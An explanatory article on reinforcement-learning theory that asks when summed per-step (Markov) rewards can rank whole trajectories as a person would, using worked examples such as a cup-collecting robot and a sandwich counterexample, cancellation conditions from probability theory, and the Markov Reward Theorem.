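# Can summed per-step rewards rank whole trajectories wrongly?

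## What does it mean for summed rewards to misrank a trajectory?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. At each step, the agent's environment is in some state (for a household robot, perhaps its position and what is on its tray). The agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. The agent's policy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A trajectory is one full run of states and actions.

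After every step the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. In most of the field this number depends only on the step just taken, meaning the state, the action and perhaps the next state. Researchers call such a reward Markov. Earlier events in the run make no difference to it unless the state itself carries a record of them. The usual way to score a whole trajectory τ is to add up its rewards, often counting later ones for less:

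G(τ) = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here G(τ) is the return, r₁ is the first step's reward, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum. With γ = 0.9, each step of delay cuts a reward's value by a tenth, so an endless stream of 1s adds up to 10 instead of growing without limit. This is a large part of why designers use discounting in tasks that have no natural end.

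### The test a return has to pass

Someone who watches a robot for two afternoons can usually say which went better without scoring each movement. A person's or designer's ranking of whole trajectories is called a global preference. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) defines a second ranking, based on the return G, which is the discounted sum of a trajectory's rewards. If trajectories A and B have the same starting state, A ranks at least as high as B exactly when G(A) ≥ G(B). The return matches the person's ranking if A has the higher return exactly when the person prefers A, and the returns tie when the person is indifferent. The return misranks a pair when it is higher for the globally worse trajectory. The person may have no preference about some pairs, and the return can't misrank those.

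The test is only whether the sums put trajectories in the right order. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of "7" means nothing by itself, because the numbers are a notation that gets its meaning from the preference it represents. Multiplying every reward by ten changes no ranking. But adding the same bonus to every step can change the ranking when trajectories differ in length, because longer ones receive the bonus more often.

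### Why the question matters

The practice of summing rewards rests on the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning, put forward in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected value of a sum of rewards, where the expected value is the average over chance outcomes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) considers it alongside computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build artificial intelligence. If some goals have no matching reward, a better learning algorithm will not solve the problem, since the agent would only get better at maximising the wrong total.

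Sutton, who proposed the reward hypothesis, still supports it. In a talk that the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) posted as *The OaK Architecture* (2025), he presented a design for a continually learning agent. The hypothesis is one of the design's three core principles, according to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"*. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, however, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count it among three dogmas that have conditioned the field. Bowling and colleagues work out which conditions a preference must meet for the hypothesis to hold, rather than giving a yes or no answer.

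Under the hypothesis, a suitable reward exists for every goal. This doesn't imply that the reward a designer writes is suitable, so a robot that behaves badly because somebody chose a poor penalty is not a counterexample.

### A robot that collects cups

Suppose a robot earns 1 for each cup it collects and loses 5 for each breakage, with no discounting. On one run it collects ten cups and breaks one thing, for a return of 10 − 5 = 5. On another it collects three cups and breaks nothing, for a return of 3. The owner prefers the second run, but the first has the higher return, so the summed rewards misrank the two runs.

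Raising the penalty to 8 corrects the ranking, because the ten-cup run then scores 2 while the careful run still scores 3. Any penalty above 7 would work. At exactly 7 the runs tie, which is also wrong because the owner is not indifferent between them.

Whether the cure works depends on the discount factor too. Let each event take one step, with the breakage coming last, and set γ = 0.9. The penalty now arrives at the eleventh step, where it counts for only about 35% of its face value, and the old error returns:

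| | Penalty 5, γ = 1 | Penalty 8, γ = 1 | Penalty 8, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten cups, then a breakage | 5 | 2 | 3.72 |
| Three cups, no breakage | 3 | 3 | 2.71 |
| Run with the higher return | ten cups | three cups | ten cups |

With that discount the penalty has to be about 11. A penalty of 8 would have been more than enough if the robot had broken something on its first step and collected the ten cups afterwards, since the return would be about −2.1. Whether a reward is right therefore depends on the discount factor used with it, which is why Muslimani and colleagues treat the two as a pair.

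The repair also covers only the runs that the designer had in mind. With the new penalty and no discounting, a run with twenty cups and a breakage scores 12, well above a run with three cups and no breakage. The owner may agree with that ranking, but an owner who thinks that no number of cups excuses a breakage needs a penalty larger than the most reward that cups can earn in one run. If that reward has no limit and every cup earns the same amount, no finite penalty is enough.

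### Wrong numbers, or no right numbers

The robot with a penalty of 5 is a specification failure, because some permitted reward would reproduce the owner's preference but the one in use does not. In an expressive failure, no permitted reward reproduces the preference.

The same robot can illustrate that as well. Suppose the permitted rewards give one fixed amount c for every cup and take away one fixed amount b for every breakage, again without discounting. Seventeen guests are coming to tea. The owner still prefers three cups and no breakage to ten cups and a breakage, because neither haul will serve the guests and the second costs some crockery. But the owner would rather have seventeen cups and a breakage than ten cups and none. Each judgement turns into an inequality:

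- 3c > 10c − b, so b > 7c
- 17c − b > 10c, so b < 7c

No values of b and c satisfy both. A penalty of 8 gets the first comparison right and the second wrong, while a penalty of 6 does the reverse. The owner's preferences are still rational, since the owner cares about reaching seventeen, which depends on the whole run. Conflicts like this can arise in runs of only two steps.

Under this definition, whether summed rewards misrank a trajectory depends on which kind of reward is permitted. If the state records how many cups the robot has collected so far, a designer can keep 1 per cup and 8 per breakage, add a bonus of 10 for the seventeenth cup, and get both comparisons right, even though the owner's preference hasn't changed. A claim that reward cannot express some goal is therefore incomplete until it specifies what the reward may depend on.

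To show a specification failure, you need a pair of trajectories that the current reward misranks and another permitted reward that ranks them correctly. The misranked pair alone doesn't show which kind of failure has occurred. To show an expressive failure, you need a proof that no permitted reward gives the right ranking. Many failed attempts at tuning don't prove this, though they may be a good reason to look for a proof. In small, fully known environments, a computer can check whether a suitable reward exists. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives algorithms that take an environment and a desired ordering and return either a Markov reward that realises the ordering or a report that none exists. They work much as the tea-party example does. A return is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so each comparison becomes a linear inequality, and standard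 methods can quickly determine whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution.

A designer can address a specification failure by changing the reward numbers, by hand or from data. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a faulty reward and corrects it using preferences between pairs of whole trajectories. It is hard to tell from such a preference which step made the difference. The preferences are also simulated from a ground-truth reward, so a correct reward is guaranteed to exist. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a similar guarantee, because it models the designer's preferences as a "true" reward over outcomes. The agent does not know this reward and maximises a proxy drawn from the same set of functions, so any gap between the two is a specification failure by construction. Work of this type can teach us a lot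 about repairing rewards, but it is not evidence that a repair is always available.

When the failure is expressive, more comparisons and finer tuning only move the error from one pair to another, as with the penalties of 6 and 8, so the designer has to change the form of the objective. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, point to linear temporal logic, in which a goal is a formula about the order of events over time, and to multi-objective reinforcement learning, which uses several rewards instead of one. They also note that designers hesitate to switch because most reinforcement learning algorithms require a Markov reward. Abel and Ho add that Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, which builds up the value of a long course of action from the values of its later parts, and many of the field's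 methods rely on it.

### Picking, ranking and gambling

How much a misranking matters depends on what the reward is used for. If the reward only has to pick out the best trajectory, an error lower in the ranking does no harm. Suppose the original example had a third run, in which the robot collects ten cups and breaks nothing. With the faulty penalty of 5, the returns are 10 for that run, 5 for ten cups with a breakage, and 3 for the careful run. The last two are in the wrong order, but an agent able to achieve the best run will still choose it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make this point in general form in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat the ordering of trajectories and the optimal policy as separate things that can be computed from a reward, and observe that someone who wants only an optimal policy can use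 any reward that has the same optimal policies as the true one.

Ranking all trajectories correctly is a stricter requirement, but there are practical reasons for it. The best run may be impossible. If a tray of ten cups always tips over, the robot has to choose between the two runs that the penalty of 5 ranks in the wrong order. An agent that learns while it works also goes through many mediocre policies before it reaches a good one, and Muslimani and colleagues argue that its performance throughout that period matters. Abel and colleagues describe a small grid world with a goal square and a square that is on fire. If the task is just "reach the goal as quickly as possible", that description doesn't distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that never leaves the starting square, though most people would say that walking into the fire is much worse.

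A ranking can also cover lotteries, which are sets of possible trajectories with a probability for each. An agent in an uncertain world chooses between lotteries, since its policy fixes only the probability of each trajectory. The reward hypothesis is also a claim about lotteries, because it refers to expected value. Muslimani and colleagues describe a car with a return of 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which beats staying parked. Someone could agree that a safe drive is better than staying parked and that staying parked is better than a crash, and still refuse that gamble. Changing the crash's return to −100 keeps the three trajectories in the same order but lowers the gamble's expected return to −1, below that of staying parked.

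## Which rankings can no per-step reward reproduce?

A robot passes two shelves, always in the same order, and takes one item from each. Both shelves hold bread and cheese. The owner wants a cheese sandwich, so the two runs that bring home bread and cheese are good, and the two that bring home two of the same item are bad. No Markov reward ranks both good runs above both bad ones, at any discount factor.

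The shelves illustrate a counterexample by Abel and colleagues, in which an agent has two states and two actions and should use each action exactly once. Write b₁ and c₁ for the rewards for taking bread or cheese from the first shelf, and b₂ and c₂ for the second. The four possible runs have these returns:

| First shelf | Second shelf | Owner's view | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| bread | cheese | good | b₁ + γc₂ |
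| cheese | bread | good | c₁ + γb₂ |
| bread | bread | bad | b₁ + γb₂ |
| cheese | cheese | bad | c₁ + γc₂ |

The two good returns add up to b₁ + c₁ + γ(b₂ + c₂), and so do the two bad ones. Both good runs therefore can't have higher returns than both bad runs, because the good pair would then have the larger total. This is true for any rewards and any γ, so tuning them can't produce the correct ranking.

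Comparing runs that start alike shows the source of the conflict. Bread then cheese beats bread then bread only if c₂ is larger than b₂, but cheese then bread beats cheese then cheese only if b₂ is larger than c₂. What the owner wants from the second shelf depends on what the robot is already carrying, and a Markov reward can't depend on that unless the state records it. The ranking breaks an axiom that Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, under which a shared first step can never reverse the preference between what follows.

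A reward can still make one of the good runs the best of the four. Suppose b₁ = c₂ = 1 and the other two rewards are 0, with no discounting. Bread then cheese scores 2, both bad runs score 1, and cheese then bread scores 0. An agent that maximises this return makes a sandwich as long as the first shelf has bread. If that shelf runs out, the agent picks cheese twice, which scores 1, over cheese then bread, which scores 0, and doesn't make a sandwich.

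Per-step rewards can reproduce fewer rankings if acceptable runs must tie exactly. Suppose a less strict owner accepts anything except two pieces of cheese. If the three acceptable runs must have the same return, then (with γ above 0) bread and cheese must earn the same reward at each shelf, so the unacceptable run ties with them too. If the acceptable runs' returns may differ, a reward of 1 for bread and 0 for cheese is enough, because the acceptable runs score 1 + γ, 1 and γ, and the unacceptable one scores 0.

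### The same steps in a different order

Per-step rewards cannot reproduce some rankings just because those rankings depend on order. In a music player with a single state, playing a given track is the same step whenever it happens. If two tracks have rewards x and y, playing x first gives a return of x + γy, and playing y first gives y + γx. The difference is (1 − γ)(x − y).

Without discounting, any two trajectories made up of the same steps in different orders have the same total reward. A listener who cares only about the order in which pieces are played therefore can't express that preference through an undiscounted per-step reward.

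With γ between 0 and 1, the difference between the two orders' returns has the same sign as x − y, so the track with the higher reward should always come first. If x = 10, y = 6 and γ = 0.9, x then y scores 15.4 and y then x scores 15. With more tracks, playing them from best to worst gives the highest return of any order, and playing them from worst to best gives the lowest. No reward can therefore fit a listener who saves the best for last, choosing x over y when there is time for only one track but wanting y then x when there is time for both. A reward can fit either preference alone. Giving y the larger reward puts x last, but then the player also picks y when there is time for only one track.

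Discounting can also create ties between runs with different steps. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example with three states and a discount factor γ of ½. One run visits s₁, then s₂, then stays in s₃ forever, while the other visits s₁, then s₃, then stays in s₂ forever. In the first run, the single visit to s₂ counts for ½, and the endless stay in s₃ counts for ¼ + ⅛ + … = ½. The second run has the same totals with the two states swapped, so any reward that depends only on the state gives both runs the same return. At any other γ between 0 and 1, the totals differ, and the designer can choose a reward that ranks either run higher.

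### A test for any finite list of preferences

A run's discounted step counts are the number of times each kind of step occurs, with a step that comes after a delay of t steps counting as γᵗ. The return is the sum of each kind of step's reward times its discounted count, so the return depends on nothing else about the run.

Now take a finite list of strict preferences: A₁ over B₁, A₂ over B₂, and so on up to Aₖ over Bₖ. Write N(A) for the discounted step counts of run A. Some Markov reward satisfies every preference on the list unless there are weights w₁, …, wₖ, none of them negative and at least one positive, for which

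w₁N(A₁) + … + wₖN(Aₖ) = w₁N(B₁) + … + wₖN(Bₖ)

If such weights exist, the two sides have equal weighted returns under every reward. But the preferences require the left side to be larger, so no reward can satisfy them all.

Conversely, if no weights balance the two sides, some per-step reward satisfies the whole list. Subtracting the worse run's counts from the better run's gives a point for each preference, in a space with one dimension for each kind of step. If no weights balance the two sides, the smallest convex region containing these points misses the origin, so some flat surface through the origin has all of them strictly on one side. The direction perpendicular to that surface, pointing to the side with the points, has one number for each kind of step, and those numbers are the reward.

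In the shelf example, two preferences with equal weights are enough for a balance. The tea-party conflict from the previous section also balances, because the preferred side has 3 + 17 cups, the other side has 10 + 10, and each side has one breakage.

The preferences of the listener who saves the best for last need unequal weights. At γ = 0.9, the preference for y then x over x then y gets weight 10, and the preference for x alone over y alone gets weight 1. On the preferred side, y counts 10 × 1 = 10 and x counts 10 × 0.9 + 1 = 10. On the other side, both tracks also count 10. As γ approaches 1, the single-track preference needs less relative weight, and at γ = 1 it needs none because the two orders tie.

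If the list includes indifference between some runs, each tie can count in either direction when checking the balance. An infinite list may have no suitable reward even when every finite part of it has one. This may be true of the ranking held by the owner for whom no number of cups excuses a breakage. *On Nonstandard Nontransitive Additive Utility* (1992) covers such infinite cases for outcomes with a fixed number of components. In those cases, a finite balancing condition is necessary and sufficient for suitable utilities to exist, provided that they may include infinitely small numbers, which ordinary rewards may not.

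### The same problem in the theory of probability

The test is older than reinforcement learning. In 1931 the mathematician Bruno de Finetti asked when a person's judgements that one event is more likely than another could come from numerical probabilities. The probability of an event is the sum of the probabilities of its outcomes, much as an undiscounted return is the sum of the rewards for the steps in a run. De Finetti proposed the axiom that if two events both lack certain outcomes, adding those outcomes to both never changes which event is more likely. In 1959 Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed that with five or more outcomes, a ranking of events can satisfy this axiom even though no assignment of probabilities produces it.

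Their counterexample, which Conder and Slinko (2004), in *A Counterexample to Fishburn's Conjecture on Finite Linear Qualitative Probability*, set out in full, carries over directly to a robot that runs errands. Number the errands 1 to 5, and suppose that there is no discounting and that the owner has these preferences:

| Better run | Worse run |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2, 4 and 5 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 and 5 |
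| 2 and 5 | 3 and 4 |
| 4 and 5 | 2 |

Each column contains errands 1 and 3 once and errands 2, 4 and 5 twice, so no reward fits all four rows. But if any one row is dropped, some reward fits the other three. For example, rewards of 5, 5, 3, 1 and 0 for errands 1 to 5 fit the first three rows. A designer who checked the owner's answers two or three at a time would therefore find no contradiction.

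Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg listed the conditions that rule out every such balance, and Dana Scott restated them in 1964. They are called cancellation conditions because the same items appear on both sides and cancel. There is one condition for each number of comparisons, and larger problems can require more comparisons to produce a contradiction. Conder and Slinko built orderings over seven outcomes that satisfy every condition up to six comparisons but violate the condition for seven, which refuted a conjecture that six would always be enough. However, with n kinds of step, a contradiction never needs more than n + 1 different comparisons, whether or not the step counts are discounted.

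Scott's version suits trajectories better than the original. As Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023) explain in *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Scott treated events as lists of numbers and proved a result for any finite collection of lists of fractions. Discounted step counts are such lists when γ is a fraction and the runs are finite. Ibeling and colleagues also connect cancellation to Motzkin's 1951 theorem, which implies that when a system of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted combination of them proves it, and the balance is that proof for a ranking of trajectories.

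Rankings that cover more runs can be easier to check. *Orders on Multisets and Discrete Cones* covers rankings of multisets, which are collections that can contain an item more than once, like an undiscounted run that repeats errands. If a ranking covers all multisets, one rule is nearly enough to ensure that summed per-step rewards can reproduce it. The rule is that adding the same items to both sides never changes the preference, even if those items are already there. It gives little assurance to the errand owner, who ranks only a few runs.

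### Finding a reward or proving that none exists

The algorithm that Abel and colleagues give for trajectories searches for the reward directly. It adds another unknown to the inequalities in the unknown rewards, a margin ε by which each better run must beat the worse one. A linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints, then makes the margin as large as possible. Without the margin, a reward of zero for every step would satisfy all the constraints by making every run tie. If the largest possible margin is zero, no suitable reward exists. The cancellation test and the linear program therefore always agree on a finite list. The program also returns a usable reward if one exists. If none exists, a balance shows the designer which preferences conflict.

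The running time grows polynomially with the length of the ranking, but the ranking can be very long. Two actions and thirty steps give more than a billion action sequences. The efficiency also depends on allowing rewards to take any numerical value. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem for rankings of policies becomes NP-hard if each reward must be 0 or 1. No efficient method is known for that version, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

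*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses the same geometry to learn weights for features of a trajectory. A person or program compares two trajectories at a time, and each answer rules out the weights on one side of a plane through the origin. If target weights exist, the remaining region narrows towards them. For the sandwich owner, one answer would require c₂ to be larger than b₂ and another would require the opposite, so no weights would remain. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, suggest that a failed linear program can be a sign to a designer that the state leaves out something the task needs.

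Abel and colleagues returned to the grid world with a goal square and a square on fire to test whether an agent could learn from a reward constructed this way. Moves slipped sideways 35% of the time. They declared two very cautious policies acceptable. Under these policies, an agent next to the fire chooses a move at right angles to the intended direction and relies on a slip to make progress. Over 50 repeats, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, quickly found one of the two policies with the constructed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled slightly further from them, because that reward makes other policies optimal. The experiment is mainly a check that the algorithm works, because the designers had to know which policies they wanted before they could construct the reward.

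### Sets of acceptable policies

Much of the 2021 paper concerns policies. Its central theorem covers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, some environment and task exist for which no Markov reward works. Abel and Ho informally restate the result for acceptable policies as holding in any finite environment, which is too strong. In an environment with one state, a designer can express any set of acceptable policies by giving a reward of 1 for every acceptable action and 0 for the rest.

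In one of the paper's examples, the agent starts in a state s₀ and never reaches a second state, s₁. Two policies that act alike in s₀ and differently in s₁ produce the same behaviour, so every reward gives them the same value. No reward can therefore express a task that accepts one policy and rejects the other, but no trajectory is misranked, since both policies produce the same one. Bowling and colleagues call this a "steady-state type" failure and consider it an unsatisfying result of defining goals by behaviour. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) excludes such cases by requiring that policies with the same discounted step counts be either all acceptable or all unacceptable.

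Another example is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. A rule in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why no reward makes exactly these four optimal. A reward only determines which actions are optimal in each state, and every policy that always chooses from those actions is optimal. For all four policies to be optimal, all four directions must be optimal in every state, so a policy that zigzags across the grid is optimal too.

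The same task can be easier to capture with a per-step reward when it is stated as a ranking of trajectories. Suppose the agent always starts from the same cell, away from the walls, and never slips. The designer can give a reward of 1 for any move from the start, 1 for going east from any cell due east of the start, likewise for the other three directions, and 0 for all other moves. Every straight run then earns 1 at each step, and any run with a turn earns less. This works because the agent's position shows which way it has been going. If the agent may start anywhere, the conflict returns, because going east from a given cell must earn more than going north if the agent entered from the west, but less if it entered from the south.

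Miura gives a geometric version of the test for policies. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its average discounted step counts. Some reward gives every good policy a value of at least a chosen threshold, and every bad policy a lower value, exactly when the smallest convex region containing the good points doesn't overlap the one containing the bad points. In the two-action counterexample the regions do overlap, because the midpoint between the good policies is also the midpoint between the bad ones. Miura instead uses two rewards, each with its own minimum. With γ = 0.9, these minimums can require the discounted number of times the agent takes the second action to be between 2 and 8. That number is 0 for an agent that never takes the action and 10 for one that always does, so the requirement rules out both, while the two mixed policies fall within the limits.

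### How often random tasks fail

To estimate how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random and ran their algorithm on them. They used 200 sets for each data point, usually in a randomly generated environment with four states and three actions, which allows 81 deterministic policies. Each set contained two policies, except when they varied the set size. The stricter of their two standards required every acceptable policy to be optimal. The looser one let acceptable policies differ in value as long as each had a higher value than every unacceptable policy.

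In nearly all settings, some sets could not be expressed. The looser standard made more of them expressible. Sets were harder to express when they were larger or when their policies differed from one another in more states.

The proof behind the algorithm helps explain why these differences matter. Under any reward, an agent can turn a suboptimal policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, improving with each change. If a reward expresses the set of acceptable policies, improvements that start from a policy in the set never leave it. It must therefore be possible to get from any acceptable policy to any other through single changes, with every policy along the way also acceptable. In the sandwich case, the policies "bread then cheese" and "cheese then bread" differ at both shelves, and changing either choice alone gives two of the same item, which is unacceptable.

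These results are good evidence that inexpressible tasks aren't confined to a few contrived cases, but we can't infer much from them about how often a designer will meet one, because people don't choose their goals by drawing policies at random. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may depend on the environments they used. They tested only sets of policies, though they expect the findings to extend to rankings of trajectories.

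### One task in several environments

A reward that works in one environment may fail in another, even for the same task. Abel and colleagues prove this with two environments that have the same states and actions. From the start, the agent moves at random to s₁ or s₂. In the first environment, action a₁ keeps the agent where it is and a₂ moves it to the other state. In the second, the two actions swap effects. The task in both is to take a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂.

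An agent that does this in the first environment ends up staying in s₁, so the designer can assign a reward of 1 to s₁ and −1 to s₂. In the second environment, the same behaviour leaves the agent in s₂, so the designer needs the opposite reward, and no single reward for states works in both environments.

The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state. If it may also depend on the action, this example no longer works, because the designer can directly reward a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on both. The grid task is such a case for rankings of trajectories. For each starting cell away from the walls, there is a reward that favours straight runs, but no single reward works for all of these cells.

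If the designer knows which environments the agent might face, the algorithm can look for one reward that satisfies the inequalities from all of them. Otherwise, the designer may choose a reward that ranks behaviour correctly in testing but incorrectly in use, even though neither the reward nor the preference has changed.

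## What must a preference be like for a sum of rewards to represent it?

A linear program can test one list of preferences in one environment. To find what all representable preferences have in common, researchers look for axioms, which are general properties that a preference either has or lacks. A suitable reward must exist for any preference that satisfies the right axioms. If a preference violates one, we can ask whether a reasonable person's preferences might violate it too.

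### From preferences to utilities

The usual starting point is a set of four axioms that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They apply to preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
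- Independence: a person who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is and however someone has weighted the coin.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Some goals with hard limits or an aversion to risk break independence or continuity. If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so we can give the worst outcome utility 0 and the best utility 1. The person's preferences then determine every other utility. For example, if the person is indifferent between a third outcome and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the third outcome has utility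 0.7.

In reinforcement learning the outcomes are whole trajectories, and the four axioms don't limit how the utilities of different trajectories relate. The sandwich owner from the previous section is an example. If the two runs that bring home bread and cheese have a utility of 1 and the other two have a utility of 0, the expected utility of a lottery is the probability of getting a sandwich. An owner who ranks lotteries by this probability satisfies all four axioms, but no Markov reward puts the four runs in the right order.

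Bowling and colleagues point out that a reward does exist if it may depend on the whole history. After each step, the designer gives a reward equal to the change in the utility of the run so far, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole run. For the sandwich, taking cheese from the second shelf would earn 1 after bread and 0 after cheese. In general, an agent would need a complete memory of the run to compute such a reward. The four axioms therefore make the reward hypothesis trivially true for history-dependent rewards, but they don't settle whether it holds for Markov rewards.

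### Three stronger axioms

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) sets out three further axioms, each stronger than the one before, and gives the form of utility that goes with each.

The weakest is memorylessness. Take any trajectory that ends in some state, and any two lotteries over what happens next. Under memorylessness, the person prefers the first lottery after that trajectory exactly when the person prefers it with no past at all. The utility of a run that begins with step t and continues with h then has the form

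u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h)

The utility u then satisfies u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h), where t·h means "t followed by h", r(t) is a reward, m(t) is a positive multiplier, and a run with no steps has utility 0. We can score each future that can follow t by its own utility or by the utility of t followed by that future. Both scores represent the same preferences over lotteries of these futures, because putting t first does not change how they compare. Two utilities for the same preferences can differ only in their zero point and unit, so the second score equals a constant, r(t), plus a positive multiple, m(t), of the first.

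Suppose a robot can wash its tray before it collects cups. Washing lowers the owner's utility by 2 units, but each cup then adds 1 unit instead of ½. With three cups to collect, washing gives a utility of 3 − 2 = 1 and skipping gives 1.5. With ten cups, washing gives 8 and skipping gives 5. The owner prefers more cups to fewer whether or not the tray was washed, so the preference is memoryless, with a multiplier of 1 for washing and ½ for skipping. But no Markov reward with a single discount factor fits it. The state doesn't record whether the tray is clean, so under such a reward the difference between washing and skipping is the same however many cups follow. The reward therefore can't rank skipping higher with three cups and washing higher with ten.

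The next axiom, additivity, rules out the dirty tray. Under additivity, a designer can replace the shared past in one branch of two lotteries with a different past, and the preference between the lotteries stays the same. Every multiplier must then be 1. The proof starts from two descriptions of the same coin toss, between a future h and nothing:

- heads h, tails nothing
- heads nothing, tails h

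If we now put step t at the front of the heads branch in both, additivity implies that the person is still indifferent. The expected utilities are therefore equal, so r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h). Unless u(h) = 0, this means that m(t) = 1 and the utility of a run is the plain sum of its rewards.

The tray owner is not indifferent between the two lotteries. Let t be skipping the wash and h be collecting ten cups. The expected utility is 2.5 in the first lottery, where the dirty tray and the ten cups come together, and 5 in the second, where they never do. Additivity implies that it doesn't matter whether they come together. It also implies that a run made of two better halves is better as a whole, which fails for the tray owner too. Skipping beats washing when nothing follows, and ten cups beat nine, but skipping and then collecting ten cups is worth 5, while washing and then collecting nine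 is worth 7.

The strongest of the three is path-obliviousness, which means that only the first and last states of a run matter. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess and tennis as examples, in contrast to gymnastics and figure skating, where judges care how the athlete performs. The utility of a run is then φ(last state) − φ(first state), where the potential φ gives each state a number. Any loop has zero utility, so a robot that fetches a cup, puts it back and fetches it again gains no more than one that fetches it once.

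| Axioms | Utility of a run | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| The four axioms alone | any value | one for each run |
| with memorylessness | r(t) + m(t) × utility of the rest | two for each kind of step |
| with additivity | r(t) + utility of the rest | one for each kind of step |
| with path-obliviousness | φ(last state) − φ(first state) | one for each state |

An ordinary discounted return belongs in the second row, with every multiplier equal to γ. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh can also place it in the third row by treating the discount as a risk that the run ends. If each step has an extra 10% chance of ending the run, the expected undiscounted sum equals the discounted sum with γ = 0.9.

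In the errands example from the previous section, no reward fitted the ranking even though adding the same errands to both sides never reversed a preference. A single axiom is enough here because it applies to lotteries over runs, and preferences between lotteries show how strongly a person prefers one run to another. But the person must then have a preference about every possible lottery, which is far more than any designer will ask about.

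### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues cover discounted and undiscounted sums with one axiom, temporal γ-indifference. The axiom relies on comparing the strengths of preferences without assigning numbers to outcomes. If a person prefers A to B exactly as much as C to D, then a fair coin toss between A and D is as good to them as one between B and C. With a weighted coin, we can also state that one preference is half as strong as another.

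The axiom uses this to fix the effect of a first step. For every step t there must be a number γ(t), from 0 to 1, for which the person is indifferent between these two lotteries, whatever A and B are:

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

If γ(t) = ½, the probabilities are ⅔ and ⅓. Putting t in front of A and B halves the difference in value between them, so the branch with t needs twice the probability to balance the branch without it. If γ(t) = 1, the lotteries are fair coin tosses, and the person doesn't care which of the two futures t delays, even if one is much better than the other.

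By the Markov Reward Theorem, a preference satisfies this axiom and the four earlier ones if and only if its utility obeys

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for some Markov reward r. To prove that the axioms imply the formula, start with the utility that the first four axioms provide, and set its zero so that the empty run has utility 0. Let r(t) be the utility of the run that consists of t alone. Then apply the new axiom with A = h and B = the empty run. The two lotteries have equal expected utilities, so after multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t),

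u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Conversely, suppose the formula holds. Then u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) and u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B) both equal r(t), so they are equal. Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by 1 + γ(t) gives the axiom.

Applying the formula repeatedly gives the utility of a whole run:

r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …

If γ(t) is the same for every step, this is the usual return. A later revision of the paper links to a formalisation of the theorem in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. We can therefore trust that the theorem follows from the axioms, but the proof doesn't show whether people's preferences satisfy them.

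Bowling and colleagues also give a procedure that builds the reward and discounts from a preference that satisfies the axioms. The procedure compares taking a step once with taking it twice in a row. If two cups are worth 1.9 times as much as one, the discount for a cup is 0.9.

Bowling and colleagues prove that the new axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may be any positive number, and to additivity if γ(t) must be 1. Their version, with γ(t) between 0 and 1, therefore allows the preferences of the owner with the dirty tray but excludes any in which a step makes later events matter more.

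### Where the sandwich breaks the axiom

Let A be taking cheese from the second shelf and B be taking bread from it. By the formula, for any first step t,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

The owner wants cheese after bread and bread after cheese, so the left side is positive for one first step and negative for the other. But the bracket on the right is the same in both cases, and γ(t) can't be negative. With utilities of 1 for a sandwich and 0 otherwise, the discount for one first step would have to be the negative of the discount for the other.

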